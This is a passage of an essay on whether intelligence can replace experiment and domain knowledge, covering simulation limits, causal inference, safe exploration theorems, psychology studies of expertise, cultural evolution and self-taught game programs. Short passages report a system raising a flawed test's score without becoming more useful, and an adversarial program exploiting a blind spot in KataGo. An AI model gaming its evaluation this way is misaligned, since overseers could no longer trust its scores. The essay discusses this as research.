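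Physicists therefore use approximations. In one common method, the time a calculation takes grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and in a more accurate one it grows with the fourth power. titotal gives a rough idea of what this means on a 128-core supercomputer:

| Electrons | Cruder method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
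| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The cruder method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. The better one is sometimes almost exact, but it misses by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Someone who has the crystal can measure the gap instead of calculating it, and the result is for the actual sample, impurities included.

titotal's readers objected that protein folding had looked just as hopeless before AlphaFold. One added that a problem can be intractable in general while the particular case somebody cares about is easy. titotal accepted that machine learning might improve the approximations, but pointed out that it usually learns from the results of existing methods and so inherits their errors. How accurate a fast calculation can be is a mathematical fact about each problem, and nobody knows it for band gaps. AlphaFold's success with one hard problem is some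 reason for hope about others, but it can't tell anyone what the limit is.

Even an inaccurate simulation can save most of the laboratory work. Materials scientists start with thousands of candidates, discard nine in ten with a rough calculation, apply a slower one to the survivors, and make only the last few. The errors matter less because the calculation only has to put the good candidates in the right region. The reader with the pinball table suggested going further by building and measuring a library of small structures, then using the measurements to predict the properties of many others. That reader thought a superintelligence could cut the number of experiments enormously but not to zero.

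### Which way the cause runs

Suppose the mathematician inherits a notebook in which the potter has scored thousands of tiles for bubbles and for crystals in the glaze. The two scores rise and fall together. Crystals may form around bubbles, or growing crystals may push gas out of the glaze and make bubbles. He wants a clear glaze without crystals, and needs to know whether removing the bubbles would prevent them.

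Let B be the bubble score and C the crystal score, scaled so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. These are the two theories:

- Bubbles cause crystals. B varies at random, and C = 0.6 × B + noise.
- Crystals cause bubbles. C varies at random, and B = 0.6 × C + noise.

All the random parts are Gaussian, and the noise has a variance of 0.64. Under both theories, each score has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the correlation is 0.6. Because everything is Gaussian, the averages, variances and correlation determine the whole distribution. Every possible notebook therefore has the same probability under one theory as under the other, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 however many tiles the notebook covers.

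He can test which explanation is right by stirring in something that gives off gas without otherwise affecting the crystals, raising the bubble score to 2. If bubbles cause crystals, the crystal score should now average 1.2. If crystals cause bubbles, it should still average 0, because the extra bubbles came from what he added.

The scores vary, so one tile isn't enough to tell whether bubbles cause crystals. If they do, it takes about nine such tiles to shift the odds by a factor of a thousand. If he raises the bubble score to 4 instead, about three are enough, provided the relation is still a straight line at that score. A good experimenter can therefore save two thirds of the firings by testing a larger change.

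He should also consider a third theory, that a hotter kiln produces both bubbles and crystals. It too predicts that adding bubbles won't affect the crystals, so he would also have to change the crystals and see whether that affects the bubbles.

Sometimes a reasoner doesn't need the intervention. If the noise isn't Gaussian, statisticians can often tell from the data alone which variable in a linear relation causes the other. A chemist might know that one of the mechanisms is impossible. The notebook might also record a night when the flue was blocked and the kiln overheated, which would serve as an unplanned experiment. Without something like this, collecting more tiles or thinking longer won't help.

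### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In all these cases, an explorer whose trial fails can try again. Suppose instead that he faces ten identical doors. One opens onto a fatal drop, and the other nine open onto rooms with different amounts of gold. He has no idea how much gold to expect. He can look into as many rooms as he likes and then take the gold from the best one.

If he opens k doors, his chance of survival is (10 − k)/10. If he survives, the chance that he has seen the best room is k/9.

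| Doors opened | Survives | Has seen the best room, if he survives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 33% | 23% |
| 5 | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| 7 | 30% | 78% | 23% |
| 9 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

No plan gives him more than a 28% chance of surviving and finding the best room, and he will probably die if he insists on being certain that he has found it. A genius and a fool who both stop after five doors do equally well, because identical doors offer nothing to reason about.

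Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove something similar for agents that learn from rewards in almost any environment. At each step the agent acts, observes something and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The value of its position is the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward for ever. The theorem uses three more ideas:

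- An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its value eventually gets as close as one likes to the best possible value from where it then stands. An agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if nobody could do better from there.
- An event remains *accessible* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would bring the event about with at least some probability e.
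- The *No Heaven* assumption is that in the agent's actual environment, its value never approaches 1.

The theorem states that, with probability 1, every event either happens to an asymptotically optimal agent or stops being accessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues chose the word "incapacitated" because a real-world agent that can no longer get into any danger has lost much of its power to act.

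The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that there is something the agent tries only a limited number of times, perhaps nine, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt and then pays the maximum reward for ever. A computer could calculate its probabilities too, so the agent must become nearly optimal there as well.
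3. The agent never makes the tenth attempt, so it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same in both.
4. In the second environment, the tenth attempt has a value of 1, while what the agent actually does has a lower value because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.
5. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try everything again and again without end. If each attempt at something dangerous destroys it with probability e, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, that is 37% after a hundred attempts and about one in 23,000 after a thousand.

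An imaginary heaven keeps the agent exploring forever, the reverse of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, in which an imaginary hell stopped AIXI from exploring. Almost the same result holds for a weaker kind of asymptotic optimality, which only requires the agent to be nearly optimal on average over time.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so we can't tell from it how soon the agent will come to harm. An agent can avoid that harm by accepting that it may never find the best course of action. As a child, one of the paper's writers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, even though that meant he might miss out on flying for the rest of his life.

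AIXI can make the same choice. In an example from the paper, one lever always pays 0.5, while another pays nothing until some unknown moment and 1 at every pull afterwards. The agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the moment will never come and a 25% chance that it has already passed. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before. Trying the uncertain lever once early on is worthwhile because the expected value is at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But once the lever has failed at step 100, the chance that it will ever pay is about 1% and another pull is worth at most 0.46, so the agent never pulls it again and won't find out if it starts to pay at step 200. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable.

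### A mentor who knows the dangers

The explorer does far better with a guide who knows something about what is behind the doors. If the guide can say which door is fatal, the explorer's chance of surviving and finding the best room rises from 28% to 100%. If the guide knows only that it is one of two particular doors, the chance rises to 89%, because the explorer can safely open the other eight. The first guide supplies 3.3 bits of knowledge and the second 2.3, and the explorer could not have worked out either, however intelligent he was.

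Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, on this principle. It never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot from watching a mentor, it is likely to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the actions it currently expects to earn the most reward. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero as it learns. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor.

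Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took 30 points from the agent at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into a trap. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. So the mentor needs to know what to avoid but doesn't need to be good at the task. The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, so it could still walk into a trap if it wrongly believed the way was safe.

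Asking for help works only if the answers carry over to new situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that in general a learner must either keep asking forever or face near-certain catastrophe, unless the mentor's behaviour is something the learner could pick up if mistakes were harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that also want high rewards. The agent in that paper starts with no knowledge of its environment and assumes that what it learns in one situation is a fair guide to similar ones. It asks for help when it sees something unlike anything in its experience, and needs to ask less and less often. Much the same assumption helped the reasoner with the three recipes, and here too it is useful only because the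 learner has experience to apply it to.

In a more recent design, from *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent avoids novelty because it believes very large losses are possible, although the real rewards are never negative. Once it is used to good rewards, it sees little to gain from anything unprecedented and a great deal to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls below a set level, and also at random, with a probability that falls to 10% by the thousandth step and 1% by the millionth. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that it doesn't cause any simply describable kind of event before a mentor has done so.

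Without a mentor, an explorer can sometimes work outwards from what it knows to be safe. The method in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) alternates between improving a model of the environment and enlarging the region that is safe according to that model. On standard control problems, the region grew without any violation of the safety limits. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can always decline to act without penalty. It can learn safely from cases close to familiar ones, but if every case is far from anything familiar, as it is for the explorer at the ten doors, the learner has no safe way to find out when acting would be beneficial.

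A clever explorer might still try to make the mistake reversible, perhaps by pushing each door open with a long pole. Then he can examine all ten rooms and risk only the pole. Much of what looks like bold exploration in dangerous fields relies on such substitutes, including wind tunnels and laboratory animals. They still require contact with the world, but without risking the explorer's life. However, he has to suspect that a door might be dangerous before he thinks of using a pole.

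### Can practice happen indoors?

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that even safe, well-designed experiments cannot supply every kind of problem. The paper addresses the idea that AI systems could improve themselves inside a data centre until they were better than people at everything. Reed warns that some of his claims are bombastic. His central claim is that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that most kinds of problem come only from slow, laborious dealings with the real world.

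Reed says most writing about a task is description or advice rather than a record of anyone doing it. Learning to negotiate from it is like learning chess from the commentary instead of the games. Computer programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Drawing better inferences from less data doesn't help if there are no relevant data. For example, Reed spends weeks planning his strategy for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and the plan is usually worthless within five minutes.

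Reed doubts that simulation can replace contact with the world, because a system that has never had access to the real task can't tell whether simulated practice is making it better at that task. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. A system that trained against such a test could keep raising its score without becoming more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

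The best reply is to accept that some contact is necessary but dispute the amount. Suppose a potter wants to find the lowest temperature, to the nearest degree, at which a new glaze melts, among 1,000 possibilities. If she fires one tile at a time and halves the range with each, she needs ten firings. With nine kilns, she can cut the range to a tenth in each round and finish in three rounds. With 999 kilns, she needs only one. If a rough calculation has narrowed the range to ten degrees, nine kilns are enough to finish in one round. Parallel tests shorten the time and good theory reduces the number of tests, so the "serial time" that Reed emphasises can shrink a great deal, but not below one firing.

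How much exploration needs contact with the world depends on the domain. Where the rules are fully known, as in chess, a program can generate real games by playing itself, and Reed's objection hardly applies. For physical problems like the glaze, a simulator can provide some of the practice, and laboratory tests can check that this practice is helping with the real problem.

Reed's case is strongest where the facts don't exist yet. He argues that millions of people reveal what they will buy only through their choices, so a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. Sampling weakens this argument, because 1,000 randomly chosen buyers are enough to estimate what share of all buyers like blue-glazed plates to within about three percentage points, however many buyers there are. But people don't always buy what they say they like, and their tastes can change once a new product is in the shops,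 so somebody has to put the plates on sale to find out what people will buy.

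## Do informed people outperform abler people who lack the knowledge?

Psychologists have compared people who know a subject well but score poorly on tests of general ability with people who score well but know nothing about the subject. Both groups did the same task.

### Baseball and football

The best-known comparison is Recht and Leslie's *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988). They gave a baseball quiz to all 624 seventh- and eighth-graders at an American school and chose 64 of them, 16 for each combination of good or poor reading and high or low baseball knowledge. Good readers scored above the 70th percentile on a comprehension test and poor readers below the 30th, and the same cut-offs on the quiz separated high from low knowledge. Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning, acted it out with wooden players on a model field, and retold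 it.

| Group | Correct moves (of 40) | Ideas retold (of 197) |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 |
| Poor readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 |

In a study by Recht and Leslie, poor readers who knew baseball retold about two thirds more of a passage about a baseball game than good readers who didn't. Recht and Leslie found no significant effect of reading ability, and concluded that knowledge can compensate for poor reading.

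*Some context on context* (2020), an essay on reading, warns that people often rely on simplified second-hand accounts of this small study. The warning is justified, because good readers did better on average at both levels of knowledge. When Recht and Leslie tested eight measures together, the effect of ability narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p was about 0.07). Their published figures imply a p below 0.01 for the moves alone or the retelling alone, although testing measures separately makes chance findings more likely. Good reading added about 19 ideas to the retelling and knowledge of baseball added about 64, so ability probably mattered, but much less than knowledge.

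The effects of knowledge and reading ability seem closer to additive than multiplicative. Knowing baseball added 63 ideas for the good readers and 65 for the poor ones, so ability could make up for some missing knowledge, but a large advantage in ability offset only a small gap in knowledge. The passage was also easy, and pupils could ask about unfamiliar words, which probably limited the good readers' advantage.

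Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, found that ability mattered even less among German children who heard and read a story about a football match. In their second experiment, 185 children retold the story, which contained 36 ideas. Seventh-graders who knew football but scored in the lower half on a verbal aptitude test recalled 19.8 ideas on average. Seventh-graders who scored in the upper half but knew little football recalled 13.1, slightly fewer than the 13.6 recalled by low-aptitude football experts four years younger. Aptitude typically explained between 1% and 3% of the variation in the children's results, while knowledge of football usually explained more than 25%. Schneider and Körkel (1989), in *The Knowledge Base and Text Recall*, retested children after about a year and again found that knowledge mattered more than aptitude.

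Ability mattered more when the task required more thought. In the first experiment, with 576 children, the story contained contradictions, such as describing the hero as fast and later as slow. High-aptitude seventh-graders noticed more of these than their classmates, whether or not they knew football. Schneider and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from an easy story. They mention an earlier study in which able children learned much more than others from a harder text about robots, which none of them knew well.

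In another study of young football experts, *Expertise, aptitude, and strategic remembering*, Schneider and Bjorklund asked children to sort and then recall football-related material. Children with high IQs remembered more at every level of knowledge, and low-IQ experts only equalled high-IQ novices. So even within one sport, how well knowledge makes up for lower ability depends on the task.

### At the racetrack

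*A Day at the Races* (Ceci and Liker, 1986) made a stronger claim about adults, that IQ had nothing to do with skill at predicting racehorses' odds. Ceci and Liker asked 30 men who regularly went to the races to predict what each horse's odds would be when betting closed. They based their conclusion on the similar average IQs of the 14 experts (100.8) and the other 16 men (99.3). Some of the best handicappers had low IQs but combined many pieces of information in complicated ways.

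Detterman and Spry reanalysed the data two years later and found that IQ correlated with picking the top horse at +0.35 among the experts and −0.25 among the others, according to *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019). This casts some doubt on Ceci and Liker's conclusion but doesn't establish the opposite one. With only 14 experts, a measured correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. *What Use Is Intelligence* (2011) makes the general point that studies of this size can detect only large relationships.

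Another limit of the study is that both groups were regulars at the track. It suggests that IQ doesn't separate good handicappers from bad ones, but it doesn't show how a brilliant person would do on a first visit. Skill at the track also isn't a general ability. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report in *A day at the stock market* that such knowledge doesn't carry over to an unfamiliar situation until somebody points out the similarity.

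### Does ability stop mattering once people know enough?

Later studies have mostly found that knowledge doesn't make ability matter less. In a study of 155 students described by Hambrick and colleagues, knowledge of poker explained about 36% of the variation in poker skills. Working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it, explained another 7%. For pianists playing unfamiliar music at sight, practice explained 45% and working memory another 7%. Neither study found that working memory mattered less to people with more knowledge or practice. *Limits on the Predictive Power of Domain-Specific Experience and Knowledge* reports the same pattern across several complex tasks.

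Some results suggest that knowledge can substitute for ability. In one study, 67 people with varying knowledge of geology mapped the bedrock of an area from the rocks visible at the surface. Good spatial ability improved the maps only for people who knew less geology. Hahn and Kellogg (2018) call this pattern compensation. They contrast it with a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which able people make better use of what they know, and cite a study of made-up baseball broadcasts as support for the second pattern.

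Ability remains useful at work even after years in a job. In data on about 16,000 American workers, test scores still correlated at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings among people with more than ten years in the job. In chess, the correlation between fluid intelligence and skill is 0.33 for unranked players and 0.10 for ranked ones. However, nearly all the unranked players were young, and researchers measured their skill differently.

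Most of these tasks test memory, comprehension or prediction, not exploration. A child who retells half an inning doesn't have to find anything that the text leaves out. The reading studies also gave the uninformed children no chance to learn the subject, which is how a capable newcomer would probably catch up. They therefore provide little evidence about how such children would perform after months of learning.

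Research careers are closer to exploration. Hambrick and colleagues cite a large analysis of the tests that American students take before graduate school. Scores on the general test correlated at 0.08 with later research output and 0.15 with citations, while scores on the test in the student's own subject correlated at 0.17 and 0.20. Knowledge predicted research success slightly better, though neither test predicted it well. Another study tracked children who had scored in the top 1% on a university admissions test by age 13. Those at the 99.9th percentile were about five times as likely as those at the 99.1st to later publish in a scientific journal. Ability therefore seems to matter in research even within the top 1%, but the researchers had all spent years learning their fields too.

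### A game without familiar objects

A direct test of exploration would vary what people know without changing their ability. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues came close in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They told players to finish quickly but didn't explain the goal. Then they changed how the game looked while keeping the layout and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

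| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as a coin for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
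| Plain blocks hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

People saved a couple of minutes by knowing what keys and spikes are for. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 did when both were plain blocks. Two broader assumptions mattered more: that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Newcomers to almost any field already make these assumptions. This supports the suggestion from the three glaze recipes earlier that a few broad assumptions can provide much of the benefit of prior knowledge.

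Without any visual clues, players took eleven times as long and moved almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the layout. The average time may understate the difficulty, because so many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. People could still solve the game, at least when dying only meant starting again.

To check whether the altered screens were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning program with no knowledge of objects on similar versions of a smaller game. The program took about as long to train whether or not the objects looked familiar, but nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. They attribute that exception to the assumption of visual similarity built into the program. Most of the difference between the human groups therefore seems to come from knowledge.

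### Practices that nobody fully understands

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people greatly overestimate what individual intelligence can do without inherited knowledge. He treats lost explorers as natural experiments. In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned to make cakes from nardoo, a local fern, and ate large amounts of it but grew steadily weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha reduced the danger, partly by washing the flour with a lot of water, but the explorers had copied only part of their method. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

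Henrich's other main example is bitter manioc, a root crop that releases cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for a couple of days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but people who rely on it can poison themselves over many years. A clever cook who tested each step by leaving it out would notice no harm and probably conclude that most of the work was pointless. Henrich thinks people do better here by copying the whole procedure than by trying to understand it.

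The manioc argument is the more convincing of the two. Burke and Wills were exhausted and had only weeks, so their deaths are weak evidence about what intelligent people could have worked out in better conditions. Nobody knows how many other explorers survived by their wits but never became famous for it. With manioc, feedback comes too late and is too hard to connect with its cause, and more intelligence alone doesn't solve that. A chemist with a cyanide test could find out within days which steps matter, but she would be using knowledge from another field to get better feedback.

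Henrich and others argue that these techniques developed not through reasoning but because people tend to copy whoever is successful, and small improvements, many of them accidental, build up over generations. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, tested this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. Participants could slide weights along its four spokes to make it go faster. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and whether its centre of mass starts in a position that gives it an extra push.

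Each participant had five tries, then passed their last two designs, with the speeds, to the next person in a chain of five. Afterwards, they predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs, with five pairs testing each of the two principles. The wheels became faster along the chains, but scores on this test of understanding did not improve. The fifth person was drawing on up to 25 tests but had run only five of them.

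In a second set of chains, people could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Derex and colleagues found that this had no noticeable effect on the rate of improvement. Most theories covered only one of the two principles, and people who inherited one of these tended to explore only what it mentioned, so they learned less about the other principle. A partial theory can therefore narrow a search without directing it to the right place, so it is less useful than the constraints in the glaze problem, all of which were true.

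Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, praised the experiment but questioned its implications. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, he pointed out that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. The participants did not move the weights at random, and they avoided changes that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. Derex and colleagues accept that intelligence plays some role.

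A more serious challenge came in 2021, when François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did improve along with the wheels. Together, the two results make it doubtful that technology usually improves without any growth in understanding. They don't undermine the weaker claim that people can improve a device well beyond what they can explain. But the wheel is a much easier case than manioc, because it had only four weights to move and gave a clear result within seconds.

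### When knowledge gets in the way

Knowledge can also make people less likely to find a better method. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest and pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems like this, he gave them jars holding 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. Most used the same method again, although they could have filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3. People who hadn't seen the earlier problems nearly always found the shorter method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set or attitude.

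Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found the same thing in chess. They gave strong players a position with a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Many players found the familiar checkmate but missed the shorter one, even though they could find it when the familiar one was unavailable. The players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

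*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects many such results. Expert bridge players adapted less easily than novices when the rules changed, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. Chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering a position when the pieces are placed at random. Radiologists, who spend their careers searching images, are no better than anyone else at finding Wally in a crowd. Kilov, a philosopher, concludes that most expertise is a large collection of narrow routines rather than a grasp of a few deep principles, and that experts look flexible because they have already met so many variations. He calls this an "archipelago of experts" and argues that an AI system made of millions of such specialists would deserve to be called generally intelligent.

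If Kilov is right, much of what looks like an expert's raw intelligence is stored knowledge, and a clever outsider must learn more than a set of principles. But some of his evidence is weaker than it seems. Random chess positions remove the regularities experts have learned, so any method that relied on them would do badly. On the Einstellung effect, Bilalić and colleagues concluded that experts become less rigid as they improve. The strongest players in their study were the least likely to miss the better move. Moderate expertise may therefore carry the greatest risk of rigidity.

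Everyday knowledge can do the same harm. In another game by Dubey and colleagues, a robot and a princess stood on a simple screen with rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much. The designers chose a game in which the obvious assumption was wrong, so the result doesn't show how often that happens. But open-ended exploration probably increases the risk, because a searcher who is sure of the goal may never discover a better one.

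### Outsiders who solve the problem

If knowledge narrows people's thinking, outsiders should sometimes succeed where specialists have failed. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani tested this in 2010 with 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. The companies' own laboratories had generally been unable to solve them. More than 12,000 scientists took part and solved about 30% of the problems. They were more likely to win if the problem was further from their field.

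This is weaker evidence for the clever newcomer than it first appears, because the sample was filtered twice. Companies post only the problems their specialists can't solve, which are far fewer than the ones they solve every day. And a biologist who sees a problem in polymer chemistry will usually ignore it unless she has an idea that might work, so the outsiders who submit answers aren't typical. The study shows that useful ideas often come from outside the field, but not that a randomly chosen outsider would do better than a randomly chosen specialist.

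The winners were also knowledgeable. Most were trained scientists, and in an earlier analysis of the same website, nearly three quarters said their solution drew at least partly on one that they or somebody else had already developed. In a well-known later case, a group in Alaska wanted a way to keep spilled oil from thickening in the cold when pumped from recovery barges. John Davis, a chemist from Illinois, knew that builders vibrate concrete to keep it flowing, and proposed using the same equipment on the oil. Although he lacked knowledge of oil spills, he knew something about concrete that the specialists didn't know or hadn't thought to use. His success supports the generalist's version of the question, not the experimenter's or the closed-room version.

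Such transfers are hard to make on purpose. Kilov describes experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in which people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of his army along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another experiment, everyone found it once they were told to use the story. Kilov argues that noticing such a similarity usually takes knowledge of both fields. Posting a problem to thousands of people makes up for this, because only one of them has to see the connection.

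## What have machines achieved without prior knowledge of a domain?

Even the people who played a video game stripped of its visual clues knew that games usually have a goal. A program can start with much less knowledge, because its designers decide what to build in. AI researchers have disagreed for decades about how much knowledge that should be.

### The knowledge principle and the bitter lesson

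In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program performs well mainly because of what it knows about its domain. They called this the knowledge principle. Feigenbaum had worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained by interviewing specialists. One of these programs, MYCIN, chose antibiotics about as well as specialists did, using several hundred rules and very simple reasoning.

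Lenat had reached the same view after writing AM, a 1976 program that explored mathematics without a fixed goal. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 rules of thumb about which ideas were worth pursuing. It rediscovered the counting numbers, the primes and the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but then it stopped producing good ideas.

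Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why AM had done so well at first. It invented concepts by making small changes to short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp closely resembles elementary mathematics, so a small change to one meaningful definition often produced another. The language itself therefore supplied knowledge of the domain. As the definitions grew longer, most changes produced nonsense. Lenat concluded that a machine needs a huge store of knowledge before it can learn much by itself. He spent the rest of his career on Cyc, a project whose staff wrote out millions of everyday facts and rules by hand.

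Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In 70 years of work on chess, Go, speech and vision, he saw researchers repeatedly build their understanding of a domain into a program. This helped at first, but then progress levelled off. The breakthroughs came from search and learning, general methods that improve as computers get faster. Sutton wanted programs that "discover like we can", rather than programs containing what people had already discovered.

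The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Lenat and Feigenbaum were describing what a competent program contains, while Sutton was describing how it should get there. A program that taught itself everything it knew and played well because of that knowledge would satisfy both the knowledge principle and the bitter lesson. They do disagree about whether a program that starts with almost no knowledge can make any progress. Sutton's examples also come from fields where faster computers allow more practice, but a faster computer doesn't allow more practice at firing a kiln.

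### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, showed that a program can get going in at least one difficult domain. The version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had begun by imitating strong human players. AlphaGo Zero saw no human games. It started with a network of random connections and improved by repeating four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. At first these estimates are worthless.
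2. A search tries out about 1,600 continuations, guided by the network, and usually settles on a better move than the network alone would.
3. The program plays both sides of a whole game this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and who actually won. The next search then starts from better estimates.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within a day.

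Still, AlphaGo Zero had great advantages over the mathematician with the kiln. It had the exact rules of Go, including how to score a finished game, and those rules describe the domain completely, so there were no hidden facts to find. Its designers also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. Each trial took only seconds of computer time. A professional who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000 games, about a thirtieth of what the program played in three days.

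The finished program also relied heavily on what it had learned. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. Without the search, its network scored 3,055, well below the 3,739 of the AlphaGo version that beat Lee. The program needed both the search and the knowledge it had learned in place of inherited knowledge.

Knowledge gained through self-play can have gaps. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained largely through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by surrounding a group of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. An amateur who studied the strategy then beat a version of KataGo in 14 games out of 15. KataGo had played millions of games, but evidently the mistake had mattered in too few of them for it to learn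 to avoid it.

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) searched for moves using a model of the game that it had learned, rather than the game's rules. The model predicted only what matters for choosing a move: the immediate reward, the likely good moves and the eventual result. With it, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and set new records on a collection of Atari video games. But it had to play the real games, which enforced the rules and reported the score. For each Atari game it used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed.

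MuZero also needed rewards that turned up often enough to learn from. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb down ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. MuZero scored zero. A person guesses that the key is worth reaching, but MuZero had no basis for preferring it to any other part of the screen, and repeated failures gave it no more information than the first.

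Better inference can replace a great deal of practice, at least in games that reward the player often. EfficientZero, a 2021 modification of MuZero, learned more from each frame, partly by comparing its predictions with the frames that followed. After about two hours of play per game, its median score on 26 Atari games was slightly above that of a human tester. Its scores were far below MuZero's, but it used about a fifty-thousandth as much experience.

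### Two worlds with a false manual

Unlike MuZero and its relatives, which learn one game at a time, language models can bring general reasoning to a new domain. *ExplorationBench* tests language models, so it is closer to the experimenter's version of the question. Its programming language, AlienCode, has 31 hidden rules, and its system of formal logic, AlienLogic, has 24 altered rules of inference. In each, a model gets a misleading manual and a few worked examples, then explores for four rounds of up to 12 experiments each. After every round, the model answers 70 unseen tasks without access to the environment, and a program checks the answers.

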